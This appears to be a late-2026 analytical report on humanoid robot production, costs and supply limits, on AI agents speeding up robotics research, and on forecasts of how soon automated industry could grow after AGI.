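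Tesla planned to produce 5,000 Optimus humanoids in 2025, according to Feedbagel's *Humanoid Robotics Industry Faces Scaling Challenges Despite Ambitious Production Targets*. Omdia says Tesla shipped a few hundred at most. Counterpoint estimates that Tesla had nearly 5 percent of the market, which implies about 800 robots.

Tesla started producing its Optimus robot on a new line in Fremont, California, in October 2026. It designed the line to make a million robots a year, a little over half the rate at which it made cars in the third quarter. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said it would take at least another year to reach 20,000 a week. 胡 (2026), in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*, reports that Tesla is still changing parts of the design to make the robot safe, reliable and long-lasting, and that Musk expects deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of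 the early robots to practise tasks and produce training data instead of doing other work, according to 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*.

Chinese makers have delivered more. AgiBot shipped over 5,000 humanoids in 2025 and 9,700 in the first half of 2026. By September it had built 20,000 in total, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). UBTECH raised its 2026 target for its industrial humanoids to 5,000, but shipped only about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half of the year. Factory capacity is an even weaker guide to shipments than a sales target. Agility Robotics had a factory that could build over 10,000 robots a year when it expected to ship "hundreds".

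### Learning curves

In many industries, the cost of a product falls by a roughly fixed share each time total output doubles. Economists call this a learning curve:

cost = starting cost × (1 − share)^(number of doublings)

Makers have built roughly 50,000 humanoids so far. Going from 50,000 to 100 million means multiplying output by 2,000, which takes about 11 doublings. Todd uses a 20 percent fall per doubling, the figure for solar power, and says that estimates for other industries range from 5 to 40 percent. Starting from $30,000:

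- at 20 percent, the robot would end up costing $30,000 × 0.8^11, or about $2,600
- at 10 percent, about $9,400
- at 5 percent, about $17,000

So a modest difference in the assumed rate changes the projected final cost more than sixfold. The formula also assumes that companies keep making much the same product. Unitree's falling average price partly reflects its introduction of the G1, which is smaller and much cheaper than the company's first humanoid. But stronger hands and better touch sensors could raise a robot's cost even as its existing parts get cheaper.

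The learning curve doesn't give dates either. It shows how cost would change if output doubled 11 times, which will only happen if people want the robots.

### Gears, magnets and batteries

Musk says Optimus has about 10,000 parts, so the supplier furthest behind limits how fast Tesla can build the robot. Tesla's managers say the hand is the hardest part of the hardware, partly because it needs custom gears.

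Magnets could also limit production. Compact, powerful motors use rare-earth magnets, most of which come from China. Musk said in April 2025 that Chinese export controls had affected Optimus. If a humanoid needs about three kilograms of these magnets, 100 million humanoids would need 300,000 tonnes, roughly a year of current world production. Mines and magnet factories could supply that over ten years with moderate expansion, but not in one or two.

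Batteries look like a smaller problem. An early version of Tesla's Optimus robot had a 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery. Tesla (2026) reports installing 13.7 gigawatt-hours of stationary storage in the third quarter, enough for about six million such robots.

### How fast production could grow

Todd argues that car factories could switch to making robots, as they switched to making planes and tanks in the Second World War. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 billion kilograms in total. If each robot weighs 80 kilograms and half of the capacity is lost in the conversion, the factories could make about 840 million robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks reaching it could take under five years. Without the car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years of annual doubling.

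His clock starts when robots can do many human jobs. Lee starts from a full prototype and expects a similar expansion to take 10 to 20 years. Past industries give some idea of which is more realistic:

| Product | Growth in annual output | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| US cars | 4,192 in 1900 to 1.9 million in 1920 | 2.3 years |
| Smartphones | about 120 million in 2007 to 1 billion in 2013 | 2 years |
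| US military aircraft | about 6,000 in 1940 to 96,000 in 1944 | 1 year |
| Humanoids (Counterpoint) | 16,000 in 2025 to over 50,000 in 2026 (forecast) | about 7 months |
| Todd's estimate with car factories | 10,000 to 1 billion in five years | 3.6 months |

Nothing else in the table comes close to Todd's fast case. During the war, the government bought all the aircraft produced and stopped the production of civilian cars. Even so, Ford started building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and didn't reach its target of one bomber an hour until 1944, using a design that another company was already building. In *How quickly could robots scale up*, a discussion of his post on the forum LessWrong, Todd accepted that incentives and coordination were probably stronger in the war.

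A doubling time isn't a completely fair test, because Todd is proposing to convert factories that already exist. But weight is a poor measure of how much of their capacity would carry over. Toyota counts about 30,000 parts in a car, so a robot with 10,000 parts has a third as many parts as a car but only about a twentieth of the weight. If parts are the better measure, half of the car industry could make about 135 million robots a year rather than 840 million. One of Todd's readers also objected that factories stop for lack of components more often than for lack of floor space, and that small, precise joints have little in common with car bodies. That reader expected the change to take 20 years.

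Durability affects how much production and repair a fleet needs. If robots last three years, a fleet of 100 million needs about 33 million replacements a year to stay the same size. If each robot needs one two-hour repair a month, the repairs would occupy about 1.3 million full-time technicians, unless robots learn to do that work.

Lee's range fits the history better if production starts from almost nothing once the prototype arrives, but it may start higher because companies are already building factories and supply chains for less capable robots. IDC forecasts over 750,000 shipments in 2030, which would mean shipments roughly doubling every year from this year's level. If output kept doubling, makers would produce about 25 million robots in 2035 and would have built 100 million in total by 2036. In that case, if a full prototype appeared in 2035, the industry could be making millions of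 them within a few years, provided the prototype used similar parts.

Cotra similarly argues that once production of good robots is clearly doubling every year, forecasters should extrapolate. Lee agrees that manufacturing costs are fairly predictable after growth has begun, but says that a robot that goes back to the factory every week won't sell, however cheap it is. The Standard's *What is Unitree and why are China's humanoid robot makers racing* notes that Unitree's own prospectus calls large-scale commercial adoption uncertain, partly because of endurance and safety. Universities and theme parks can absorb tens of thousands of robots a year, but probably not 25 million. Annual doubling into the 2030s therefore depends on humanoids becoming good enough for ordinary paid work well before they match people.

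## Whether advanced AI would bring capable robots sooner

If AGI arrives while robots are still clumsy, companies could use it to improve them. It could write their control software, design better robotic hands and plan factories with fewer tasks that require hands. Some people therefore expect AGI to shorten what would otherwise be a long wait for capable robots. One of them, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, and that building the machines it needs would be fairly straightforward.

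How much time AGI would save depends on how much of the remaining work is thinking:

time left = building and testing + (thinking ÷ speed-up from AI)

Suppose good robots are ten years away at today's pace, with six years of design and programming and four of building and testing. If AI does the design and programming 20 times faster, the wait falls to 4.3 years. Doing it 1,000 times faster would save less than four more months. To get much below four years, AI would have to make some physical tests unnecessary or help people run more of them at once.

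### Measured help with robot software

*Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 test of how much Anthropic's model, Claude, could help people who knew little about robots. Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers into two teams, only one of which could use Claude, and gave each a day to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks, while the other finished six and needed a hint from the organisers. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot's camera and laser sensor, because the internet offered many methods and some false information about them. The team without Claude was quicker at writing a program to steer the robot, though its driver had to work from still pictures. With only two teams, some of the difference could be due to who was on each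 team.

In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) later repeated most of the tasks without the human teams. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 9 minutes 35 seconds for four tasks that had taken the team with Claude 181 minutes and the other team 361. Most of the time saved was in getting sensors and software to work together. A researcher only had to plug in a laptop, type the first instruction and approve the model's commands. Opus 4.1, the model from the first experiment, had been unable to do the tasks alone, and Anthropic had made no particular effort to improve its models at robotics in between. Opus 4.7 still couldn't nudge the ball home accurately, and the test didn't include low-level control of the robot's legs.

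Anthropic's *Project Pilot* reports a harder test, in which 15 models wrote software for a drone that had to find a person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs, which ran the test, divided the job into five parts and compared each model's program with one its staff had written with the help of coding agents. Claude Fable 5 matched the staff's program on four parts in its best runs, but on only three on average. Its weakness was turning video into an accurate map. On a real drone, its program followed a person better than the staff's program did, but it also flew into a wall that it mistook for a doorway. Across all the models, reliable success came about six months after the first success.

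In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had coding agents improve the skill of real two-armed robots. The agents read research papers, changed the training code, ran experiments and kept what worked, none of which required much manual skill. The robots reached a 99 percent success rate on tasks such as putting pins into small holes and cutting a zip tie.

The 99 percent figure allows up to eight retries. A robot that succeeded on only about 40 percent of independent tries would also reach 99 percent, although these robots could adjust after seeing a try fail. People first had to provide a few minutes of example successes and failures, and give feedback on the agents' programs for judging results and resetting the scene. After that, the agents worked alone.

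Using eight robots instead of one made the research only about 2.5 times faster, cutting the time needed to learn to push a T-shaped block into place from about five hours to two. With more robots, the agents spent more time reading each other's work, and the robots were idle for more of the time. Faster models would reduce that idle time, so physical trials weren't yet the only limit on speed.

A rising success rate can also mean that an agent has had more attempts, not that it has improved. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two explanations using seven language models, 330 simulated tasks and five real ones. Some agents kept a library of code and notes from earlier tasks, and others started each task afresh. The library raised the success rate by 12 percentage points on average where a model already succeeded 30 to 80 percent of the time, by 3 points where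 the model was weaker, and by about 1 point where it was stronger.

Models could also learn from each other's code. On the hardest group of simulated tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47 percent without a code library, 42 percent with its own and 61 percent with another model's. Sharing code therefore spreads both good routines and mistakes quickly. General routines for grasping carried over to new tasks and to a different simulator, but solutions to particular tasks did not. The real robot succeeded more often during practice than in new scenes that people had set up.

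Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-6 Astra scored 88 percent on the real tasks when it controlled the robot itself, but only 41 percent when it wrote a program to do so. The programs were faster, taking a median of 3.8 minutes per attempt compared with 12.8 under direct control. Turning what Astra can do slowly into software that a cheap robot can run quickly is a separate problem from doing the task at all, and is still unsolved, although Fable 5.1 scored about the same with both methods.

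Agents are not yet better than people at every part of this research. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) describes a system that trains and tests robot controllers unattended. In the one series of training runs Yu measured, the system did not choose better versions of the controller than a person would have. Much of the work is also ordinary troubleshooting. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes an agent that trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk and had to deal with start-up faults in the simulator as well as questions about learning.

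AI already speeds up the development of some robot software, well before AGI. That should shorten the gap between AGI and human-level robots, unless AI speeds up AGI research even more.

### Simulators, bodies and factories

Better simulators could reduce the number of physical tests needed, which faster thinking alone can't do. Building one mostly takes programming and physics, both of which suit AI. Fable 5 made a crude simulator during the drone test. It drew an estimated map of the surroundings, then tested its program on it before submitting the program. The map was wrong in places but still helped the model catch some bugs.

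The difficulty is knowing whether a simulator is accurate. In the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, all three coding agents learned to push the T-shaped block in simulation, but two failed with a real robot because friction and the block's movement varied between trials. An AI could write a more detailed simulator, but someone would still have to measure how real objects slide, bend and stick.

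There is much less evidence about AI designing robot bodies. Ilie and colleagues leave the question for further research. An AGI could probably produce many designs for a hand in a day, and it would learn where the robots fail by operating them. But someone would still have to run each promising hand for weeks to find out how durable it is.

Companies can avoid some of these problems by changing the work. A robot doesn't need a hand to hold a screwdriver or welding torch if an engineer bolts the tool to its arm. Guide pins can line up parts as they slide into place. A robot that can't repair a machine in a cramped space may be able to replace the whole module, which can then be repaired at a workbench. AI could also make it easier to connect the equipment. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes a standard way for AI agents to operate laboratory and factory devices,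 which the company says cuts set-up from weeks or months to hours or minutes.

This approach works best in new factories. Old houses will still have pipes behind walls and screws that only a human hand can reach. AGI could therefore lead to largely automated factories long before it leads to robots that can do a plumber's work.

### The jobs an automated economy needs

In a 2026 series called *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder analyzes how much physical work robots would have to do before industry could expand without people. He discussed the series with Fin Moorhouse in the Forethought podcast episode *How fast is post-AGI growth*.

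He starts from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. The entry for aluminium, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of metal. Companion tables show what buildings and equipment each industry uses. The method then has four steps:

1. Replace each industry's workers with the robots and computer chips needed to do their jobs.
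2. Find the mix of industries that grows fastest when they reinvest everything they make.
3. List the occupations that those industries employ today.
4. Split each occupation into tasks using O*NET, and weight each task by the number of people who do it.

The second step removes most of the jobs that people mention when they doubt that AI can automate the economy. Steelmakers need machinery and power, but nobody needs a waiter or a babysitter to build another steelworks. What remains is mostly construction, metalworking, machinery and energy. Binder sorts the tasks in those industries by what it would take to automate them:

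| What the task requires | Share of labour |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it is no longer needed, or an AI working remotely | more than half |
| Operating a machine such as a crane or truck | 6% |
| Reading instruments, measuring or inspecting | 8% |
| Moving around and using hands | 33% |

The remote tasks are mostly routine paperwork, data collection and coordination. For the next two groups, AGI would need sensors and a connection to the machine, but no robot hands. Only the last third needs general manual skill, and about half of that is in factories, where engineers can control the surroundings. Another 32 percent of the manual work is in the field, and the remaining 18 percent, or about 6 percent of all the labour, is in maintenance and repair. Maintenance and repair jobs are the hardest to automate because every breakdown is different.

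If the breakdown is right, industry could start to expand itself before robots matched people at physical work in general. But the shares depend on Binder's judgement of what each task requires. He also didn't check construction work task by task. He mainly argues that it looks coarse and heavy enough for machines, but a robot that can lift a steel beam may still struggle to guide it into place in the wind.

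### From output to doubling time

To estimate how fast this economy could grow, Binder compares what its capital produces with what the capital is worth. Suppose all the machines, buildings and power plants are worth $100, and each year they produce $60 of new ones after replacing whatever has worn out. If the owners reinvest everything:

growth rate = net output ÷ capital = 60 ÷ 100 = 0.6 a year

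doubling time = 0.69 ÷ growth rate = about 1.2 years

(The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, and the formula assumes that new capital starts producing immediately.)

Today's economy can't do this because it wouldn't have workers for the extra factories. People consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Once companies can build robots to do the work, it makes sense to reinvest far more.

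The full calculation does the same thing for every industry at once, so that growth in robot factories can't run ahead of growth in steel or electricity. It assumes complete automation but otherwise uses production methods from 2017. Binder gets a doubling time of roughly a year, with variations that depend on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Factories run as hard as in a national emergency, with construction delays and costlier mining | 1.2 years |
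| The same, but every factory runs around the clock | 9 months |
| Half of all output goes to reinvestment | 20 months |
| Solar, batteries and nuclear power replace fossil fuels | closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Companies redesign production for cheap robot labour | 4 to 8 months |

The last row comes from a later part of the series. It assumes that companies would stop building offices and other things that only human workers need, and run the average plant more like the best ones. They would also choose cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. They could also return to older methods. A steel mill from 1947 needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery, which is an advantage if robots are cheap. Binder is most confident about the offices and less confident about how far companies could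 cut the cost of machines.

Forethought also arrives at about a year, using two simpler methods. The first divides the value of US manufacturers' physical capital by what they produce in a year:

$5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion a year = 2.1 years

Forethought attributes these figures to the Bureau of Economic Analysis but prints them in billions, which must be a slip, because the US economy produced about $26 trillion in 2022 and manufacturing accounts for roughly a tenth of it. The error doesn't affect the result, because both numbers are wrong by the same factor. Compounding would shorten the 2.1 years to about 1.4. Forethought instead reduces two years to one by assuming that AI management would make factories two to four times as productive. It also leaves out the mines and power plants that the factories would need.

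The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and twice as productively would earn $240,000 a year, enough to recoup a price of $100,000 in five months. Forethought raises this to between one and two years because companies would have to build new factories quickly, which is expensive. It then halves the figure because it assumes AI would take over the cognitive work, which accounts for half the cost of making robots.

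A short payback time doesn't mean that the number of robots can double that quickly. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock, so it pays for itself in six weeks. The economy in his calculation still takes about a year to double, because its power stations, steelworks and machine tools have to double too. For the same reason, making robots and chips ten times as expensive barely slows its growth.

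The agreement between Binder and Forethought is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because Forethought thanks Binder and a colleague for suggesting its first method and gives less weight to its second. Forethought's note also opens with a doubling time of one year but ends with a less confident "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Forethought expects growth to speed up as robots get cheaper, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. It uses fruit flies, which can double in number within days, as a guide to how fast machines might eventually reproduce.

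### The first few years

Growth would start slowly because the US economy is set up to make consumer goods and services. *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics*, also by Binder, models the change industry by industry while keeping people's consumption at today's level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, since the country makes little of either compared with what rapid growth would need. Electricity and other utilities grow slowest because they are already large and need a lot of equipment. At today's working hours, their first doubling takes 4.3 years, the second 1.9 years, and the third 1.5 years.

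Running everything around the clock would shorten the first doubling to 2.4 years, but construction delays would bring it back to about four. If people also saved only 30 percent of income, and new capital took a year to come into use, the first doubling would take 6.7 years. There would be about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. That is slower than Todd's fastest forecast for converting car factories, but faster than Lee's 10 to 20 years.

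How much investors put in at the start matters surprisingly little. In a simplified version of the model, a project that receives 13 percent of national output each year doubles total output in about five years, while one that receives 0.1 percent takes about twelve. Once the automated factories are large enough, most of their growth comes from their own output.

These models measure time from the point when AI and robots can already replace every worker. If AGI came first, engineers would still have to work out which robots to build. Binder expects this to add little delay, because they could improve the designs during the expansion and leave the hardest tasks to people in the meantime. Even if he is right, robots would need several years after AGI to take over most physical work.

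The model also assumes that a planner directs investment perfectly from the first day. Real companies would build some of the wrong factories and wait to see whether the first ones made money. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems fair, because the calculation sets a limit on how fast industry could expand with known methods, and the forecast depends on how close people would choose to get to that limit.

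### What could slow the expansion

Minerals look like a minor constraint at first, because mining is only about 1 percent of output. Binder finds that even if extracting copper, nickel, lead and zinc took two to three times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall by only about 0.02 a year. Oil is more of a problem, because cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power would slow growth but not stop it.

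Solar panels impose another limit, since each one has to generate the energy used to make it before it can add to the total. One commenter on Forethought's note on the forum LessWrong raised this payback time as an obstacle. Another replied that nothing in physics requires it to be as long as a year, since some plants can double within days. That reply is about what technology might eventually achieve, so the objection still applies to the panels that companies can build now.

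Chip production may be harder to expand than the tables suggest. One reader of Binder's series argued that even huge spending might not double advanced chip production every year, because the industry is so complex and new plants take so long to build. Binder answered that chips make up a small share of the capital needed, so companies could afford to overbuild. But the tables record only what industries paid for equipment in 2017, so they can't show how long it takes to train suppliers or get a new chip plant working properly.

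Another common objection is that no one would buy so much. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so demand could last for at least three doublings of output if people had the money. After that, growth would depend more on what governments and the owners of the machines wanted, such as weapons or more factories. Some people who expect AI to transform science still reject the whole forecast. *The limits to explosive growth*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, predicts that technological progress will accelerate sharply but describes a gap of "orders of magnitude" between its view and that of forecasters of explosive growth.

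Permits could be a bigger constraint on expansion than raw materials. The doubling times of four to eight months assume that AGI removes all the time companies now spend on regulation. Binder accepts that rules would slow deployment, but expects competition to prevent a complete stop. If one US state banned automated factories, a neighbouring state could take the business, and countries would worry about falling behind their rivals. Competition is a stronger reason to expect expansion to start somewhere than to expect it to be fast, because power lines would still have to cross land where people live.

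Regulators would also have reason to keep robots away from the public at first. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday situations chosen to reveal failures. The models nearly always behaved well when they only had to describe what they would do, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. A fenced factory with no people inside avoids most of this danger, so safety rules would probably delay home robots more than robots that make other robots.

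Some tasks may resist automation for much longer, especially repairs that depend on touch. Binder replies that people freed from other jobs could do them. If one task in 20 still needed a person, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because the whole workforce could move into those remaining tasks. That is more than four doublings, which would leave years to automate the rest. Growing the full 20-fold would require people to be willing to do this work, able to learn it and living near the factories. If Binder is right, a rapidly growing industrial economy could still need human manual labor to keep running for years after AGI.

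## Forecasts of the gap between cognitive and physical automation

Binder and Forethought work out how fast an automated economy could grow, but not when AGI or capable robots will arrive. Forecasts of those dates come from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting sites and expert panels. Hardly anyone has asked these forecasters how long the gap will be, but it is easy to estimate if the same people gave dates for both cognitive and physical automation. In the oldest answers, researchers expected physical automation to come first, with robots folding laundry decades before AI could do research mathematics.

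### What AI researchers used to expect

The research group AI Impacts has helped run three similar surveys of people who publish at major machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports answers that 352 researchers gave in 2016. They estimated when 32 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do the task within a year if it chose to. Only about 25 to 50 people answered for each task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers an October 2023 survey of a larger group, which included the same tasks and seven new ones and received about 250 answers for each.

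The table gives the year by which respondents together saw an even chance of success.

| Task | 2016 survey | 2023 survey | Done by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | early 2022 | by 2033 | Not at that speed |
| Assemble any LEGO set | late 2024 | by 2033 | Apparently not |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets | 2028 | by 2033 | Possibly |
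| Install the wiring in a new home | not asked | 2040 | No |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a student mathematics contest | 2050 | by 2033 | Almost certainly |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems | 2059 | 2045 | Yes, or nearly |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | not asked | 2050 | Yes, with a mathematician |

In 2016, researchers expected laundry to be automated about 38 years before research mathematics. In 2023, they still expected a robot to wire a house ten years before AI solved something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Alpöge and Claude proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, 24 years before the forecast date of 2050. The survey asked for a solution without further human input, so a strict judge might not count a proof that a mathematician worked on. But few people would now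 expect a qualifying proof to take until 2050.

Laundry, by contrast, has probably missed its forecast. In 2016, the median respondent gave it a 90 percent chance by mid-2026. Robots can now fold towels, but they still do most household tasks much more slowly than people. The miss isn't certain, because the question requires only that a laboratory could reach a shop worker's speed within a year if it tried, and that may be possible. The running forecast looks better. In August, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human sprinter, though a sprint doesn't test whether a robot can run five kilometres through city streets.

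These researchers also expected AI to translate well by 2024 and write good school essays by 2026, so they didn't expect physical work in general to come first. The 2016 list had only three physical tasks, none of them much like a plumber's daily work, and they were compared with the work of the world's best mathematicians.

The questions about whole jobs make a fairer comparison, and respondents still expected physical work to be automated before cognitive work. North American respondents in 2016 expected machines to replace surgeons in 41 years and AI researchers in 124. Respondents from Europe and Asia also put surgeons decades earlier. When researchers in 2023 named a job likely to be among the last automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. Construction and repair didn't make the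 top five. AI researchers may overrate the difficulty of their own work, but the belief that AI will automate thinking first was not standard among them as recently as 2023.

### Why "every task" comes decades before "every occupation"

All three surveys asked some respondents when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The answers are far apart:

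| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The difference is odd because an occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task a nurse does can do a nurse's job. Both questions also excluded jobs where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and concerned what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

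The 69-year gap may reflect more than how long people expect robots to lag behind AI. Grace and colleagues suggest that people may imagine handling objects when they think about jobs but not when they think about tasks, but they also list other possible causes. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had just considered four particular jobs and named one that would be hard to automate, which may have made automating all occupations seem harder. Some may have imagined adoption despite the instructions. Grace and colleagues don't know which explanation is right.

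The jobs that respondents named are evidence against the explanation based on robots. The people who gave 2116 had just been thinking about the last jobs to be automated, and they named jobs in computing and science most often. If they had doubted that machines would ever be dexterous enough, more of them should have named electricians. Roboticists didn't expect a much longer wait than other AI experts either. In a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, which Grace and colleagues cite, the median date for a similar milestone was 2065 among roboticists and 2061 among other AI experts.

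No one has measured how much of the 69-year difference is due to wording, but wording can have large effects. In 2023, half of the respondents gave the year in which they saw a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, which should lead to the same date, but their combined answer was 34 years away. That 17-year gap is a quarter of the 69-year difference. Wording could explain all 69 years, since the two questions are nearly the same. AI Impacts could test this by asking a random half of its next respondents about "every task, including physical ones".

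AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two questions instead. The median expert then sees a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. The middle half of experts put the chance by 2048 between 1 and 60 percent. Combining the questions avoids choosing between their wordings, but the combined forecast provides no evidence about a gap between AI and robots.

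### Questions with and without a robot

A pair of questions on the forecasting site Metaculus comes closer to measuring the gap. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asks when a single AI system will pass several tests. The physical test is to assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car. The system must also pass a two-hour Turing test, using text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it as an AI. The prediction market Manifold has copied these conditions. The companion question on Metaculus, about a "weakly general" AI system, has no robotic condition.

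These are the median dates, with the range that Metaculus shows beside them where one is available:

| Date of reading | Without a robot | With a robot |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | August 2027 (March 2026 to March 2031) | October 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | |
| Mid to late 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |
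| November or early December 2026 | | April 2030 |

The gap between the two median dates fell from about six years to three within a year. Almost all of the change came from the question that involves a robot, while the median for the other question moved later and then back again. The two forecast ranges still overlap by more than a year and a half, so forecasters don't rule out both milestones arriving at about the same time.

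Even three years may overstate how much longer forecasters expect robots to take. The "weakly general" system faces easier tests, so part of the gap reflects harder questions and conversation rather than robotics. Building a model car also takes only one robot at one table, so the forecast date is closest to the controller date, though the task places some demands on the robot's hand. That date is weak evidence of when robots will be cheap or common.

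In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters also gave a 74 percent chance that before 2030 someone will sell a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video for under $20,000. That is a low bar, since Unitree already sells its G1 for $13,500, and a robot that learns a few tasks from video could still be of little use to an employer.

Forecasters on Metaculus don't seem to expect robots to transform the economy soon after AGI. A small group of 35 gave a median forecast of 7.4 percent annual world economic growth five years after AGI. At that rate the economy doubles in about ten years, compared with roughly one year in Binder's calculation. Another 28 forecasters expected 39.7 percent of the relevant US population to be in work by then. That would be a steep fall from about 60 percent today, but many people would still be working.

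### The expert panel and the scenario writers

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and others every month, along with "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that defined AGI by non-physical work alone. The definition requires that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercial AI system outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

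The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

The panel expects AGI without robots about 20 years after Metaculus expects a general AI system with a robot. The panel defines AGI more strictly and is more cautious about AI in general, so the difference between these dates doesn't show that robots will come first. A gap between two forecasts is only meaningful if the same people made both under similar conditions, which makes the Metaculus pair more useful than it first looks.

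People who write detailed scenarios also disagree more about when AGI will arrive than about what follows it. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median AGI date of around 2031, while Erdil has argued that AGI is several decades away. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* attributes much of this disagreement to how they interpret benchmarks. Erdil can expect scores to rise quickly and still doubt that high scores mean AGI is close. The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecast earlier. Its November 10, 2026 update is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", and Metaculus lists the update beside its question as a reason to expect AGI sooner.

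Combining these dates with Binder's model gives a rough estimate of when robots would be common. The model projects about 20 million robots four years after machines become able to replace every worker. That would be 2031 if machines reached that point in 2027, or 2035 if they reached it at Lifland's earlier date. Both estimates are optimistic because they leave no time between AGI and a robot good enough to mass-produce. On Erdil's view, robots would come much later, mainly because AGI would come later.

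### Ten years or fifty

The widest disagreement is about self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain and expand themselves with no human labour. In June 2026, Cotra thought it more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. Lee's median was 50 years, with a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, so his dates allow for a gap of 40 years. Cotra expects companies to automate software and physical production in parallel, so any gap would be short. But self-sufficiency would come much later than capable robots, because machines would also have to run every mine, power plant and chip factory they depend on.

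Some of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee has little to do with robot bodies. Cotra gives some weight to a route that avoids humanoids, in which very intelligent AI directs laboratory work and develops tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Her overall odds include this route, so her odds for the ordinary route through robots must be lower. Lee finds it plausible that such a new technology would take decades to develop.

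Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that no one has written down. Lee thinks that if every worker in the chip industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much depends on knowing the right settings for each machine. Cotra replies that companies would profit from training AI on this work, and that a capable enough AI could do a new job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Progress in mathematics is only weak evidence for her view, because a chip factory gives slower and more expensive feedback than a proof checker.

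Both named things to watch over the next two or three years. Six months is a short test, but several have already moved:

| What to watch | Who named it | Since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose robot software | Cotra | Much better, especially since September |
| Quality of robot hands | Cotra | Sales rising fast, but little evidence on durability |
| Number of humanoids | Both | Over 38,000 shipped in nine months, against 16,000 in all of 2025 |
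| Cost and ease of repair | Lee | Prices low for simple models, repairs mostly unreported |
| Humanoids replacing workers, not just specialised machines | Lee | About 18 percent of first-half shipments went to factories and logistics |
| People needed to produce chips and power for AI | Cotra | No clear change |

Cotra said that a complete lack of progress in general-purpose robotics would lead her to forecast later dates, but rapid progress followed within three months. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026; the leading model's odds of success on them then rose 21-fold by late November. Nine of the top ten models in its index were released in those three months.

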